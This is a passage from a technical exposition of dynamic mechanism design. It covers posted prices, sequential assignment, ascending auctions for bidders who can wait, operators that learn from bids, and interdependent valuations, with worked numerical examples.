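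Their auction also works for several identical items. It achieves at least a quarter of the best total value in hindsight if there are many items and bidders, every bidder leaves immediately after arriving, and the seller chooses a date by which half of the bidders can be expected to have arrived. In simulations with one item, 20 periods and up to 100 bidders who stayed longer, it reached about 93% of the best value as the number of bidders grew. That was slightly less than the original auction achieved when the seller knew the true number of bidders and nobody used false names.

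Checking identities makes these lies harder but does not stop them, since a bidder can ask friends or relatives to bid on its behalf. *False name proof mechanism for time window coverage tasks in mobile crowdsensing* mentions several mechanisms that resist false names, designed for systems that collect data from people's phones. Much less is known about agents with dynamic types. Todo (2020), in *Mechanism Design with Uncertainty*, leaves for future work the question of whether the best mechanisms can still resist manipulation when agents' preferences change over time.

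## Posted prices and auctions that reach the same allocation

When every agent needs an answer in the period it arrives, the operator can post a price and let each agent accept or decline it, without asking how long the agent can wait or even what the resource is worth to it. If agents can wait, a single price is no longer enough, but in some cases a series of ordinary auctions leads to the same allocation and payments as the dynamic pivot mechanism.

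### Prices for agents who cannot wait

Suppose that one agent arrives in each period, wants one unit from a fixed stock, and leaves for good if it does not get one immediately. Nobody discounts the future. Let $V_n(c)$ be the expected total value of $c$ units to later arrivals when $n$ periods are still to follow. If the operator serves the current agent, later arrivals can expect $V_n(c-1)$ instead of $V_n(c)$. No other agent is present, so this loss is the whole externality, and both online VCG and the dynamic pivot mechanism charge

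$$p_n(c) = V_n(c) - V_n(c-1).$$

The price does not depend on the agent's report. The efficient policy serves an agent with value $v$ when $v + V_n(c-1)$ is at least $V_n(c)$, or equivalently, when $v$ is at least the price. The operator can therefore post the price and let the agent decide.

This makes honesty a dominant strategy because later events cannot change the price. A bad forecast makes the allocation less efficient but gives nobody a reason to misreport.

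Suppose values are equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. In the last period an unsold unit is worthless, so the price is 0. With one period to follow, the operator could keep the unit for an agent who values it at 1/2 on average, so the price is 1/2. That makes the unit worth more one period earlier, because the operator can then sell to the next agent if its value is above 1/2 and otherwise wait for the last one:

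$$\mathbb{E}[\max(v, \tfrac12)] = \frac{1 + \tfrac14}{2} = \frac58.$$

The price with two periods to follow is therefore 5/8. If the operator has two units at that point, the two later agents could take one each, for an expected total of 1. Selling one unit now leaves them with 5/8, so the price is 1 − 5/8 = 3/8. The other prices follow in the same way:

| Units left | Last period | One period to follow | Two periods to follow | Three periods to follow |
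|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.625 | 0.695 |
| 2 | 0 | 0 | 0.375 | 0.5 |
| 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.305 |

With two units available and three periods remaining after the first, the first agent faces a price of 0.5. The price for the next agent rises to 0.625 if the first agent buys and falls to 0.375 if it declines.

The same calculation accounts for the forecast of arrivals. If the last agent arrives with probability $q$, the price in the period before is $q/2$, which is 0.25 when $q = 0.5$. An operator who wrongly assumed that the agent was certain to arrive would charge 0.5 and turn away agents with values between 0.25 and 0.5, which would lower the expected total value by about 0.03.

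If several agents arrive in the same period and want the last unit, the externality each imposes by taking it includes the loss to the others. The pivot payment of Bergemann and Välimäki then equals the price in a second-price auction with the posted price as the reserve. With one arrival still to come, an agent with a value of 0.8 pays 0.6 if its rival values the unit at 0.6, and the posted price of 0.5 if its rival values it at 0.3.

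### Objects of different quality

Telescope slots, dormitory rooms and machines of different speeds vary in quality, and everyone may agree on which are better. Gershkov and Moldovanu (2008), in *Efficient Sequential Assignment with Incomplete Information*, study an operator who gives such objects to agents who arrive one after another and cannot wait. Each agent can use one object, and an agent of type $x$ values an object of quality $s$ at $s \times x$. Every agent therefore values better objects more, and agents with higher types gain more from an increase in quality.

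If all the agents were present at once, the agent with the highest type should get the best object, the next highest the second best, and so on. When agents arrive in sequence, the operator has to decide how good an object to give the current one before seeing who comes later. Cyrus Derman, Gerald Lieberman and Sheldon Ross solved this problem in 1972 for one arrival per period and an operator who can see each agent's type. Their solution divides the range of types into intervals. An agent in the highest interval gets the best remaining object, an agent in the next interval gets the second best, and so on.

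With uniform types, three machines left and two periods still to come after the current one, the cutoffs are 5/8 and 3/8, as in the price table. These are the expected types of the agents who will later get the faster and the slower of the two remaining machines. The current agent should take the fastest machine only if its type is higher than the expected type of the agent who would otherwise get it.

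The cutoffs do not depend on how fast the machines are. Suppose the operator can give the current agent either the faster or the slower of two machines. The current agent's gain from the faster machine is its type times the difference in speed. The loss to whoever gets the other machine later is that agent's expected type times the same difference. The operator therefore only has to compare the current agent's type with the later agent's expected type. With ten different machines, it has to calculate cutoffs only for each number of machines left, from one to ten, instead of for all 1,023 possible sets of machines.

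In the 1972 problem the operator knew the types. Gershkov and Moldovanu (2008), in *Learning About The Future and Dynamic Efficiency*, show that it can reach the same allocation when types are private, provided that it knows their distribution and does not have to learn it from the bids. Agents with higher types get better objects, so a suitable list of prices will lead each agent to choose the object meant for it. Number the remaining objects from best to worst, with qualities $s_1 > s_2 > \dots > s_k$ and cutoffs $y_1 \ge y_2 \ge \dots \ge y_k$, and set $s_{k+1} = 0$. The price of object $j$ is

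$$P_j = \sum_{i=j}^{k} (s_i - s_{i+1})\, y_i.$$

Suppose the three machines have speeds of 10, 4 and 1. Only three agents remain, so the lowest cutoff is 0 and the slowest machine is free. The middle machine costs 3 × 3/8 = 1.125. The fastest costs 6 × 5/8 = 3.75 more than that, for a total of 4.875. An agent of type 5/8 gains 1.375 from either of the two faster machines, so any agent with a higher type prefers the fastest.

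These prices are also the VCG payments. With machines of speeds 10 and 4 available, the two later agents can expect 10 × 5/8 + 4 × 3/8 = 7.75. If the current agent takes the fastest machine, they can expect only 4 × 5/8 + 1 × 3/8 = 2.875. The difference is 4.875.

The same method works when agents arrive at random moments, using cutoffs that the operations researcher Christian Albright derived in 1974. Suppose one agent arrives per hour on average, and types follow an exponential distribution with a mean of 1, so that higher types are steadily rarer. One machine of speed 1 is left, and it becomes useless at a deadline $\tau$ hours away. Let $y$ be the expected value of keeping it. An agent's type exceeds $y$ with probability $e^{-y}$, and if it does, it exceeds $y$ by 1 on average. An additional hour before the deadline therefore adds value at the rate

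$$\frac{dy}{d\tau} = e^{-y}, \quad\text{which gives}\quad y = \ln(1+\tau).$$

The price is about 2.40 with ten hours left and 0.69 with one hour left, and it reaches zero at the deadline.

Gershkov and Moldovanu also show that the expected total value rises when types are more spread out around the same mean, even if all the objects are identical. With one unit and two arrivals, the expected value is 0.5 if every agent values the unit at exactly 0.5, 0.625 if values are uniform between 0 and 1, and 0.75 if each value is either 0 or 1 with equal probability. The operator can turn away an agent with a low value and wait for the next, so it gains more from high values than it loses from low ones.

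### Requests of different sizes

Agents may also need different amounts of the resource. Dizdar, Gershkov and Moldovanu (2009), in *Revenue Maximization in the Dynamic Knapsack Problem*, consider an operator with a fixed capacity and a deadline. Each agent needs a quantity $w$ and gets no value from less. Both $w$ and the agent's value per unit are private information. The title refers to the problem of packing the most valuable set of items into a knapsack of limited size.

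If later arrivals can expect a total value of $V(c)$ from a capacity of $c$, the externality of a request for $w$ units is $V(c) - V(c-w)$. Suppose three machine hours are left and one more agent will come, equally likely to have a one-hour job worth 4 or a three-hour job worth 18. The expected value to that agent is 0.5 × 4 + 0.5 × 18 = 11 if three hours remain, and 0.5 × 4 = 2 if one or two remain. The current agent therefore pays 9 for one hour, 9 for two and 11 for all three. The first hour costs 9 because selling it rules out the three-hour job. The second adds nothing to the price because the next agent's expected value is the same with one hour left as with two.

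An agent cannot gain by requesting less capacity than it needs, but it could request more and leave the rest unused. Dizdar and colleagues show that agents will therefore request what they need only if the total price never falls as the quantity rises, although the price per unit may fall. The externality prices meet this condition because taking away more capacity never leaves later arrivals better off.

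A seller who maximises revenue may want to charge less in total for a longer job than for a shorter one. Suppose there is a single buyer, whose value per hour is drawn from an exponential distribution with a mean of 10 if the buyer needs up to two hours and 4 if the buyer needs more. If the seller could see how many hours the buyer needs, the best price would be 10 per hour for a short job and 4 per hour for a long one. But then two hours would cost 20 and three hours only 12, so a buyer who needs two would ask for three.

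The externality price also changes after every period and every sale. Dizdar and colleagues find that a revenue-maximising seller with a large stock and many periods can earn close to the maximum expected revenue with prices that depend on the quantity but never change over time. Suppose request sizes are uniformly distributed between 0 and 2 units and independent of the value per unit. If the seller has 100 units and enough demand to sell them all, their bound guarantees that such prices earn at least 94% of the maximum. Jung, Song and colleagues (2024) derive the revenue-maximising mechanism for a related problem with a perfectly divisible good in *Optimal Mechanism in a Dynamic Stochastic Knapsack Environment*.

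Another advantage of fixed prices is that buyers gain nothing by postponing a purchase. Under the prices in the earlier table, they can gain by waiting. With one unit and two periods to follow, an agent who values the unit at 0.65 gains 0.025 by buying at 0.625. If it could wait and reach the operator before the next arrival, it would pay 0.5 and gain 0.15.

### Auctions for bidders who can wait

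When agents can wait, the externality depends on who else is waiting, so the operator cannot calculate it from the forecast alone. Said (2010), in *Auctions with Dynamic Populations*, asks whether auctions could reveal the missing information. Both experience and experiments favour rising-price auctions over mechanisms that ask agents for their values directly. In a 1993 proposal for selling radio spectrum, Barry Nalebuff and Jeremy Bulow reported that even economics doctoral students had trouble understanding the rules of a VCG-type auction. Rising-price auctions also led to more efficient allocations than sealed bids in laboratory studies that Said cites.

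In Said's model, as at Jane's ice-cream stand, new supply arrives each period and unsold units perish. The numbers of units and new buyers are random. Each buyer wants one unit and stays until it gets one or randomly drops out, with the same probability for every buyer. The efficient policy is to give the available units to the buyers present who value them most.

The seller holds an ascending auction in every period. The price starts at zero and rises continuously, and all buyers can see when someone drops out. A buyer who drops out cannot return until the next period. Once the remaining buyers no longer outnumber the units, each gets one unit and pays the price at which the last buyer dropped out.

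A buyer who loses one auction can bid in the next, so it should not bid up to its full value. It should drop out when winning now would gain it no more than it expects to gain by waiting. For example, suppose everyone at Jane's stand knows that buyer 3, who values a cone at 60, will come in the second hour. Buyer 2 values a cone at 80 and expects to win the second auction for 60, a gain of 20. It therefore drops out of the first auction at 80 − 20 = 60. Buyer 1 wins and pays 60, which equals the loss its presence causes the other buyers.

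The price is also right when the newcomer's value is unknown. In an example from Said (2009), an earlier version of the paper, buyer 1 values a unit at 2/3 and buyer 2 at 1/2. A third buyer will come tomorrow with a value between 0 and 1, and there is one unit on each day. If buyer 2 loses today, its average gain tomorrow is

$$\int_0^{1/2} (\tfrac12 - u)\,du = \frac18,$$

so it drops out at 1/2 − 1/8 = 3/8. The VCG price is the same. Without buyer 1, buyer 2 would get today's unit and the newcomer would get tomorrow's, for an expected total of 1. With buyer 1 present, these two have only tomorrow's unit, which the one with the higher value gets, for an expected 5/8.

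Said proves that this match holds in general. Without the winner, the strongest loser would have received today's unit but would not have been there to add value in later periods. The others therefore lose the strongest loser's value for the unit minus its expected future marginal contribution. The strongest loser can expect to gain that contribution in later auctions, so it drops out when the price reaches this same difference.

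### Why everyone has to bid again

Said, citing earlier work by Thomas Kittsteiner, Jörg Nikutta and Eyal Winter, notes that a series of sealed second-price auctions would reach the same allocation as the dynamic Vickrey-Clarke-Groves mechanism if all the buyers were present from the start. The series fails when new buyers arrive, because the value of losing an auction depends on the rivals a buyer will face in later ones, and some buyers know more about those rivals than others.

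Suppose there is one unit today and one tomorrow, nobody else will arrive, and the discount factor is 0.9. A and C took part in yesterday's auction, so A, who values a unit at 10, knows that C values one at 2. B has just arrived, values a unit at 8, and guesses that C values one at 6. If A loses today, it expects to pay 2 tomorrow, a gain worth 0.9 × (10 − 2) = 7.2 today, so it bids 10 − 7.2 = 2.8. B expects to pay 6 tomorrow, so it bids 8 − 0.9 × (8 − 6) = 6.2 and wins, even though A values the unit more. The total value is 8 + 0.9 × 10 = 17, but it would be 10 + 0.9 × 8 = 17.2 if A got today's unit and B got tomorrow's.

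An ascending auction gives B the information while it is still bidding, which publishing the bids afterwards would not do. C drops out when the price reaches 2, because it has no prospect of winning tomorrow either. B now knows that it would pay 2 tomorrow, so it stays in only up to 8 − 0.9 × 6 = 2.6. A is willing to go to 2.8, so A wins at 2.6. This is again the pivot payment, since B and C would have had 8 + 0.9 × 2 = 9.8 without A and have 0.9 × 8 = 7.2 with A.

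For this to work, C has to bid today even though A already knows C's value from yesterday. In Said's equilibrium, every buyer starts each auction as if it knew nothing about the others, and newcomers learn as much during the auction as anyone else. Returning buyers lose nothing by ignoring what they already know, because the same information will come out again as the price rises. They also have no reason to bid low today to seem weak tomorrow, since their rivals will judge them only on tomorrow's bidding.

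Said's auctions meet the same periodic ex post standard as the dynamic pivot mechanism, even though buyers can now try to mislead each other in every auction. They still depend on the forecast. In the example with values of 2/3 and 1/2, if buyer 1 knew that the newcomer would not bid, it could let buyer 2 win today and take tomorrow's unit for free, gaining 2/3 instead of 7/24.

Said shows that the same auctions maximise revenue when the seller adds a suitable minimum price, provided all buyers' values come from the same distribution and that distribution meets a standard condition. For values uniform between 0 and 1, the minimum price is 1/2. The results no longer hold when buyers want several units, because a buyer who already has some units has different aims from one who has none, and bidding again cannot remove that difference.

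### When the highest bidder should not win

Bergemann and Välimäki (2010), in *Supplement to "The Dynamic Pivot Mechanism"*, show a case where ascending auctions work and a small change that makes them fail. In the case that works, the facility runs one job per period, the jobs are worth 10, 6 and 2, and the discount factor is 0.9.

We can find the bids by working backwards from the third period, when only the job worth 2 is left and runs for free. In the second period, its owner will pay at most 2 − 0.9 × 2 = 0.2 to run it one period earlier. The owner of the job worth 6 wins at that price and gains 5.8, so in the first period this owner will bid only up to 6 − 0.9 × 5.8 = 0.78. The owner of the job worth 10 could also wait and pay 0.2 in the second period, so this owner will bid up to 10 − 0.9 × 9.8 = 1.18 in the first. This owner wins and pays 0.78, the same payment as under the dynamic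 pivot mechanism.

The auctions fail for the user with a new job worth 5 in every period and the rival with a single job worth 4. Always serving the first user is worth 5 / (1 − 0.9) = 50 in total. If the auctions produced this outcome, the rival would never win, so losing today would be worth nothing to it and it would bid up to 4 in every period. The first user would then gain only 1 per period, or 10 in total.

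But the first user can get rid of the rival by letting it win once. The rival runs its job and leaves, and from the next period on the first user has the machine to itself for free. This is worth 0.9 × 50 = 45, far more than 10, so the first user drops out of the first auction. The total value falls to 4 + 45 = 49. Bergemann and Välimäki show that the first user will outbid the rival in every period only if

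$$v_1 \ge \frac{v_2}{1-\delta},$$

where $v_1$ is the value of each of its jobs and $v_2$ the value of the rival's job. With a rival's job worth 4, each of the first user's jobs would have to be worth at least 40, although serving the first user is efficient whenever they are worth more than 4.

The auction charges the first user the rival's full value of 4 in every period. Under the dynamic pivot mechanism, the user pays 0.4 per period and gains 46 in total, and so has no reason to let the rival go first. Bergemann and Välimäki conclude that no one has yet devised suitable auctions for scheduling problems of this kind.

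## When today's arrivals reveal future demand

So far, no agent's report could change the operator's forecast of later arrivals. With one unit left and one period to follow, the price is 0.5 whether today's agent values the unit at 0.1 or at 0.9. But operators often learn about demand from their customers. A busy morning may mean a busy afternoon, and a high first bid for a new service may mean later customers will value it highly too. An agent's report then changes the forecast the operator uses to compute that agent's charge.

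### Hiding to keep the operator waiting

The independent-arrivals condition excludes this. Let $A_t$ be the list of agents who arrive in period $t$, with their types, and let $k_t$ be the operator's decision in that period. The condition is

$$P(A_{t+1} \mid A_1,\dots,A_t,\, k_1,\dots,k_t) = P(A_{t+1} \mid k_1,\dots,k_t).$$

The probabilities may differ from one period to the next, so the operator can plan for a known rush hour. They may also depend on the operator's decisions, since a long queue may put customers off. But given those decisions, future arrivals must be independent of past ones.

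Cavallo, Parkes and Singh give a counterexample in which at most one more agent will arrive. In a version with one machine hour, user A values the hour at 8 and must leave tonight, while user B values it at 2 and can wait. If no third user has arrived by tonight, the operator expects one tomorrow who values the hour at 20 with probability 0.9 or at 4 with probability 0.1. Holding the hour then has an expected value of 0.9 × 20 + 0.1 × 4 = 18.4, which is more than A's 8, so the operator turns A away.

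Suppose that the last user, C, arrives today, values the hour at 4 and can wait. If C reports today, the operator knows that nobody else is coming and gives the hour to A. If C doesn't report, the operator turns A away and waits for the user who would value the hour at 20. C then reports tomorrow, outbids B and pays 2, for a gain of 2. The hour goes to C, who values it at 4, instead of A, who values it at 8.

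The honesty proof for the dynamic pivot mechanism assumes that an agent cannot affect what the others could have had without it, but C can. By the time C reports, A has left and the others have only 2 to lose. C knows that the user worth 20 is not coming, because C has come instead. If arrivals were independent, that user would be just as likely to come whether or not C was there. The operator would then have been right to turn A away, and C would have to outbid the later user.

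Charging C for the change in the forecast would give it even more reason to hide. The operator expects a total of 18.4 before C's report and only 8 after it, so C would have to pay the difference of 10.4 for reporting.

### Bids that move the forecast

Gershkov and Moldovanu study the same difficulty with agents who cannot wait and so can lie only about their values. The operator does not know how values are distributed and learns about the distribution from each report. It must decide each agent's allocation and collect payment while that agent is present.

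In a case modelled on their example, the operator has one unit, and one agent arrives today and another tomorrow. Demand is equally likely to be low, with both agents' values uniformly distributed between 0 and 0.6, or high, with both uniformly distributed between 0.6 and 1.4. A bid up to 0.6 reveals that demand is low, so tomorrow's agent will value the unit at 0.3 on average. A higher bid reveals that demand is high and the average is 1.0. Efficiency requires the operator to serve today's agent if its value is between 0.3 and 0.6 or above 1.0, so the operator should serve an agent with a value of 0.5 but refuse one with a value of 0.8.

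No payment made today can induce both of these agents to be honest. Let $p$ be the payment from an agent who reports 0.5 and gets the unit, and $r$ the payment from one who reports 0.8 and gets nothing. Either may be negative. Honesty requires

$$0.5 - p \ge -r \quad\text{and}\quad -r \ge 0.8 - p,$$

so $p - r$ would have to be at most 0.5 and at least 0.8. Any premium for the unit that an agent worth 0.5 will accept is also acceptable to an agent worth 0.8.

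The online VCG mechanism would charge 0.3 to an agent who reports 0.5. An agent who values the resource at 0.8 can therefore report 0.5, pay 0.3 and gain 0.5. Tomorrow's agent loses 1.0 on average as a result, but the false report has lowered the operator's estimate of that loss. A static VCG mechanism avoids this problem because it needs no forecast.

If the operator has to collect payment today, it must accept less than full efficiency. Gershkov and Moldovanu (2011), in *Optimal Search, Learning and Implementation*, prove that agents will report honestly only if a higher report never lowers the expected quality of what they receive. They also find that the best policy meeting this requirement uses no lotteries. It divides the possible values into intervals and gives better objects to agents in higher intervals. With a single unit, the policy is a posted price, and the best price is one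 of the values at which the operator is indifferent between selling now and waiting.

In the example, the candidates are 0.3 and 1.0. At a price of 0.3, the operator wrongly serves agents worth between 0.6 and 1.0. At a price of 1.0, it wrongly refuses agents worth between 0.3 and 0.6:

| Policy | Expected total value |
|---|---|
| Efficient policy, if the operator could see values | 0.738 |
| Posted price of 1.0 | 0.700 |
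| Posted price of 0.3 | 0.688 |
| Posted price of 0.65 | 0.662 |

The last price, 0.65, is the average value of tomorrow's agent before anyone has bid. It does worst because any agent willing to pay 0.65 must come from the high-demand case, in which tomorrow's agent is worth 1.0. The operator should therefore consider what a sale at a given price would reveal about future demand when setting the price.

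This can happen even when the forecast rises smoothly with the first bid. In one of Gershkov and Moldovanu's examples, values are uniform between 0 and 1 with probability 0.2, and otherwise they cluster near 1, with the distribution function $F(x) = x^{12}$. The forecast rises so steeply in places that the efficient policy serves agents with values between about 0.51 and 0.69, refuses those between 0.69 and 0.895, and serves those above. The best policy that keeps agents honest is to post a price of about 0.895.

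### How quickly the operator may learn

Gershkov and Moldovanu study the setting of the previous section, with objects of different quality and one arrival per period. They show that when payments are immediate, the operator can carry out the efficient policy with privately informed agents if and only if the types to which the policy assigns each object form an interval, in every period and after every history of reports. The example violates this condition because the types that should get the unit fall into two separate ranges.

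They also give a sufficient condition that is easier to check. With learning, the cutoffs in the efficient policy, which are later agents' expected types, depend on the current agent's report. If every cutoff is differentiable in that report with a slope always below 1, the efficient policy can be implemented. The cutoffs then rise by less than the report does, so an agent with a higher type never loses its claim to an object because its report raised expectations about later agents.

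Suppose values are uniform between 0 and an unknown maximum $W$. The operator believes that $W$ is at least 6 and exceeds any larger number $w$ with probability $(6/w)^2$. One unit is left and one more agent will come. After a bid of $x$, Bayes' rule gives an expected later value of

$$0.75 \times \max(6, x).$$

This rises by at most 0.75 for each additional unit of the bid. The operator should serve every agent whose value is at least 4.5, so it can charge 4.5.

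To get truthful reports, the operator now has to charge the critical value, the lowest report that would still have won, rather than the expected externality. An agent with value 10 causes an expected loss of 7.5 to the later agent but pays only 4.5. If the operator charged 7.5, the agent would report 5 instead and pay 4.5 anyway.

Earlier agents' reports can still affect the price. If an agent had bid 8 for another unit the day before, the price would be 5.33 instead of 4.5. The change would not affect that agent, who has already left. To set this price, the operator needs to know the actual bid, but an operator who only posts prices sees just whether the agent accepts. Gershkov and Moldovanu note that such an operator therefore learns less than one who asks for values, and later allocates less well.

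With many arrivals, each report affects the forecast for everyone who follows, and the effects accumulate. Gershkov and Moldovanu's 2011 paper therefore gives two sets of conditions on the learning process, each sufficient but not necessary. Both require that a higher report never make the operator more pessimistic. If one report rises by some amount, the first set also requires that the next agent's expected value rise by no more than that amount divided by the number of agents still to come. The second also requires that every percentile of the next agent's value rise by no more than that amount divided by the number of agents observed so far.

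The first bound is tightest at the start of a long problem, when an operator typically learns fastest, while the second becomes tight only after most of the learning is over. In one standard case, values are normally distributed with variance 1 around an unknown mean, and the operator's initial uncertainty about the mean is also normal, with variance $1/\tau$. After $m$ reports, raising one of them by 1 shifts the whole forecast by $1/(\tau+m)$, which is less than $1/m$, so this case meets the second bound for any number of periods.

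These conditions assume that the operator updates its beliefs by Bayes' rule. In *Non-Bayesian Optimal Search and Dynamic Implementation*, Gershkov and Moldovanu (2010) find two other learning procedures that let the operator achieve efficiency much more widely. But they conclude that when agents have several independent pieces of private information, such as separate values for unrelated objects, an operator that learns from bids generally can't achieve efficiency with immediate payments.

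### Waiting to see who comes

In the case with values of 0.5 and 0.8, honesty returns if the operator can send the bill tomorrow. It charges today's agent, if served, whatever value tomorrow's agent reports. This is the payment under the delayed VCG mechanism, and today's report can no longer lower it:

| Today's agent is worth | It reports | Expected gain if it pays the forecast | Expected gain if it pays tomorrow's reported value |
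|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| 0.8 | 0.8 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.5 | −0.2 |
| 1.2 | 1.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| 1.2 | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.2 |

An agent with a value of 0.8 knows from that value that demand is high, so it expects to pay 1.0 and prefers to go without the resource. Gershkov and Moldovanu show that the operator can always implement the efficient policy if it can delay payments until no more agents will arrive. Delaying payments has no such advantage when the distribution of values is known and types are independent.

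The delayed payment also stops user C from hiding, but the operator loses money. Without C's report, the operator would have turned A away, waited in vain for the user worth 20, and given the hour to B for a value of 2. By reporting promptly, C raises the others' total value from 2 to 8, so the delayed rule pays C 6, which is more than the 2 C could gain by hiding. A pays 4, the value C would have had from the hour, and B pays nothing. The operator therefore pays out 6 and collects 4, for a loss of 2.

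Gershkov and Moldovanu doubt that delayed payments are practical when arrivals are far apart. An early customer may have gone out of business by the time the last one arrives. The contract has to cover many possible futures, and someone has to enforce payments for decisions made long ago. The agent who values the unit at 0.5 also has a one-in-six chance of making a loss, because tomorrow's agent may value it between 0.5 and 0.6.

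If today's agent has taken the unit, tomorrow's agent, who is the last, gains nothing from any report, but its report determines how much today's agent pays. Gershkov and Moldovanu assume that it tells the truth because it has no reason to lie. But today's agent could offer it a small bribe of 0.1 to report zero, and both would be better off at the operator's expense.

### When one agent knows what a resource is worth to another

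In these examples, an agent's report matters to others only because it affects the operator's forecast. In other cases, the agent's information is directly relevant to what the others would gain. An oil company that has surveyed a stretch of seabed, for example, knows something about what the drilling rights are worth to its competitors. Economists call such values interdependent.

Liu (2018), in *Efficient dynamic mechanisms in environments with interdependent valuations*, adapts an example from the economists Partha Dasgupta and Eric Maskin. Firms A and B compete for a licence worth $2s - 1$ to A and $3s - 6$ to B, where $s$ is the amount of oil in the area. The amount is either 4 or 6, and only A knows which. If it is 4, the licence is worth 7 to A and 6 to B, so A should get it. If it is 6, the licence is worth 11 to A and 12 to B, so B should get it. A would therefore have to give up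 the licence when the amount is 6, even though the licence is worth more to A then than when the amount is 4.

As before, the conditions on the premium A pays for winning contradict each other. It must be at most 7 for A to accept it when there is little oil, and at least 11 for A to decline when there is a lot. The ordinary VCG payment fails for the same reason the online payment did, because A could report 4 and pay B's supposed value of 6 for a licence worth 11.

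Around 2000, Dasgupta and Maskin, and separately Philippe Jehiel and Benny Moldovanu, worked out when a static mechanism can succeed. Each agent's information must reduce to a single number, and that number must affect the agent's own value more than its rivals' values, which is called the single-crossing condition. A fails this condition because each extra unit of oil adds 2 to A's value and 3 to B's. When each agent has several pieces of information, and these are statistically independent across agents, no mechanism is generally both efficient and Bayes-Nash incentive compatible, whatever payments it uses.

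Liu's way out is to pay A later, using information that A does not control. Suppose the government will auction a second, neighbouring area next year, and that B will learn how much oil it holds. The two areas hold the same amount with probability 0.75. If A gives up the first licence, the government pays it 4.5 should B later report 4 for the second area, and 14.5 should B report 6. When A knows that the first area holds 6, it expects

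$$0.25 \times 4.5 + 0.75 \times 14.5 = 12,$$

which is more than the 11 it would get from the licence. When the first area holds 4, it expects 7 from giving up the licence and 7 from keeping it, so it has no reason to lie. (Payments of 3 and 15 would give A exactly B's profit, 6 or 12, and make honesty strictly better in both cases.)

B's own report about the second area needs no such help, because B's value rises faster than A's as the amount of oil increases. If B reports 6, it gets the second licence and pays 11, but if it reports 4, A gets the licence.

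Liu extends this to any number of agents and periods. An agent's payment in each period depends on its own report in the previous period and the others' current reports. On average, it gives the agent the value that the others got from the previous decision, so the agent again shares the operator's aim of maximising the total. The mechanism is periodic ex post incentive compatible, but it requires correlation over time. For any decision and any current information of the others, each of an agent's possible signals must imply a different forecast of the others' next reports, one that is not a mixture of the forecasts implied by its other signals. If there is a last period, the operator must be able to solve that period's problem by static means, because nobody will report afterwards.

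The same idea works in Liu's repeated auction, which gives the object to the lowest bidder. Suppose two bidders each receive a signal, and each values the object at its own signal plus twice the other's. With signals of 3 and 1, the values are 3 + 2 = 5 and 1 + 6 = 7, so the bidder with the lower signal should win. In equilibrium each bids three times its signal, so the bids are 9 and 3. The winner pays the other bid, 9, and later makes or receives a further payment based on the loser's next bid. If each bidder's next signal is expected to equal the average of today's two, the winner can expect to get back 4 in today's money. Its expected net payment is therefore 5, the object's value to the loser.

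### Large bets and missing money

The size of these payments depends on how closely the signals are related. If the two oil areas matched with probability 0.55 instead of 0.75, giving A exactly B's expected profit would mean paying A 39 if B later reports 6 and charging A 21 if B reports 4, even though A had reported honestly and given up a licence. Liu therefore lists demanding assumptions: agents must be indifferent to risk, able to bear any loss, and unable to default or collude, and everyone must agree on the probabilities.

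Liu also points out that with an infinite horizon, the same kind of payment could support any allocation rule, efficient or not. Jacques Crémer and Richard McLean had earlier reached a similarly general result for static auctions by using correlation between agents' current signals. Liu regards both results as somewhat unrealistic. Correlation within a period is also less reliable when there are several periods. In one of Liu's examples, a firm learns in advance whether its signal will tend to match its rival's or differ from it. If the firm lies about this and later about its signal, it can win a licence worth 11 for an average payment of 7.

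Noda (2019), in *Full surplus extraction and within-period ex post implementation in dynamic environments*, avoids that kind of correlation for a related reason. An agent should still want to report honestly after seeing its rivals' current types, but once it has seen them, the operator can no longer use them to check its report. The operator can instead check today's report against next period's types, which nobody has seen when the report is made.

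Noda distinguishes two degrees of correlation. Under weak detectability, the operator can make honesty optimal for a given allocation rule whatever the agents' values are. The operator doesn't have to deter lies that leave the decision unchanged, so Noda's condition for efficiency requires less correlation than Liu's. Under strong detectability, the operator can also choose how much each type of agent ends up with, including nothing. If the first period satisfies the strong condition and every period satisfies the weak one, the operator can run the efficient policy and collect all of the policy's expected value.

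In theory, enough correlation prevents a deficit on average. Noda requires only that agents be willing to join at the start, but an agent could later expect a loss and want to quit. To keep agents from quitting, each pays a deposit at the start as large as the worst expected loss it could face from any later point, and gets it back with interest at the end. Agents without the cash for this deposit could not take part.

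Without such correlation, avoiding a deficit is harder than with private values. The dynamic pivot mechanism avoids one by charging each agent for what the others could have had in that agent's absence. With interdependent values, that amount depends on the agent's own information. Only A can say what the first oil area would have been worth to B alone, so the operator cannot base a charge on that value without giving A a reason to lie.

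Even in Liu's oil example, the government loses money on average. It pays A an average of 12 in the half of cases where B gets the first licence, or 6 overall, and it collects 11 from B in the half where B gets the second, or 5.5 overall. The government can close this gap by charging B at least 1 for the first licence, which doesn't change anyone's incentives because B has no influence on who gets it. *Supplement to "Efficient dynamic mechanisms in environments with interdependent valuations"* (Liu, 2018) adjusts the payments more generally so that the operator expects no deficit. It also covers signals that evolve independently, where later reports cannot serve as a check. Efficiency then requires a dynamic version of the single-crossing condition.

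Another solution bases payments on agents' realized gains. In a two-stage mechanism that Claudio Mezzetti proposed in 2004, B would drill and then report its profit, and A would receive that amount. A would then give up the licence only when B can earn more from it. But B's report affects only A's payment, so B, like the last agent in Gershkov and Moldovanu's delayed scheme, has no incentive to report accurately. Swaprava Nath and colleagues removed this weakness in 2015 with a dynamic mechanism that makes honesty strictly better than lying.

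All of these remedies require agents to remain reachable after the operator has served or refused them, which Liu notes may be a problem when agents come and go. New arrivals also bring information that changes what the resource is worth to everyone already present, and an agent may have its own reasons to choose when that information arrives.

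## Balancing the budget and resisting collusion

An operator that runs the dynamic pivot mechanism usually collects a surplus. For a company that owns the resource, this is income. But *Efficiency and Redistribution in Dynamic Mechanism Design* (Cavallo, 2008) describes a city that lends a mobile health clinic to one of five poor neighbourhoods each week. The city needs honest reports of who can use the clinic best, but any payments it collects to get those reports leave the people the clinic is meant to help worse off.

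The payments can be large. In the earlier example with bidders X, Y and Z, Z holds the object forever, gaining 9.5 and paying 8.15 in every period. X and Y get nothing, so the three bidders together keep only 14% of the total value.

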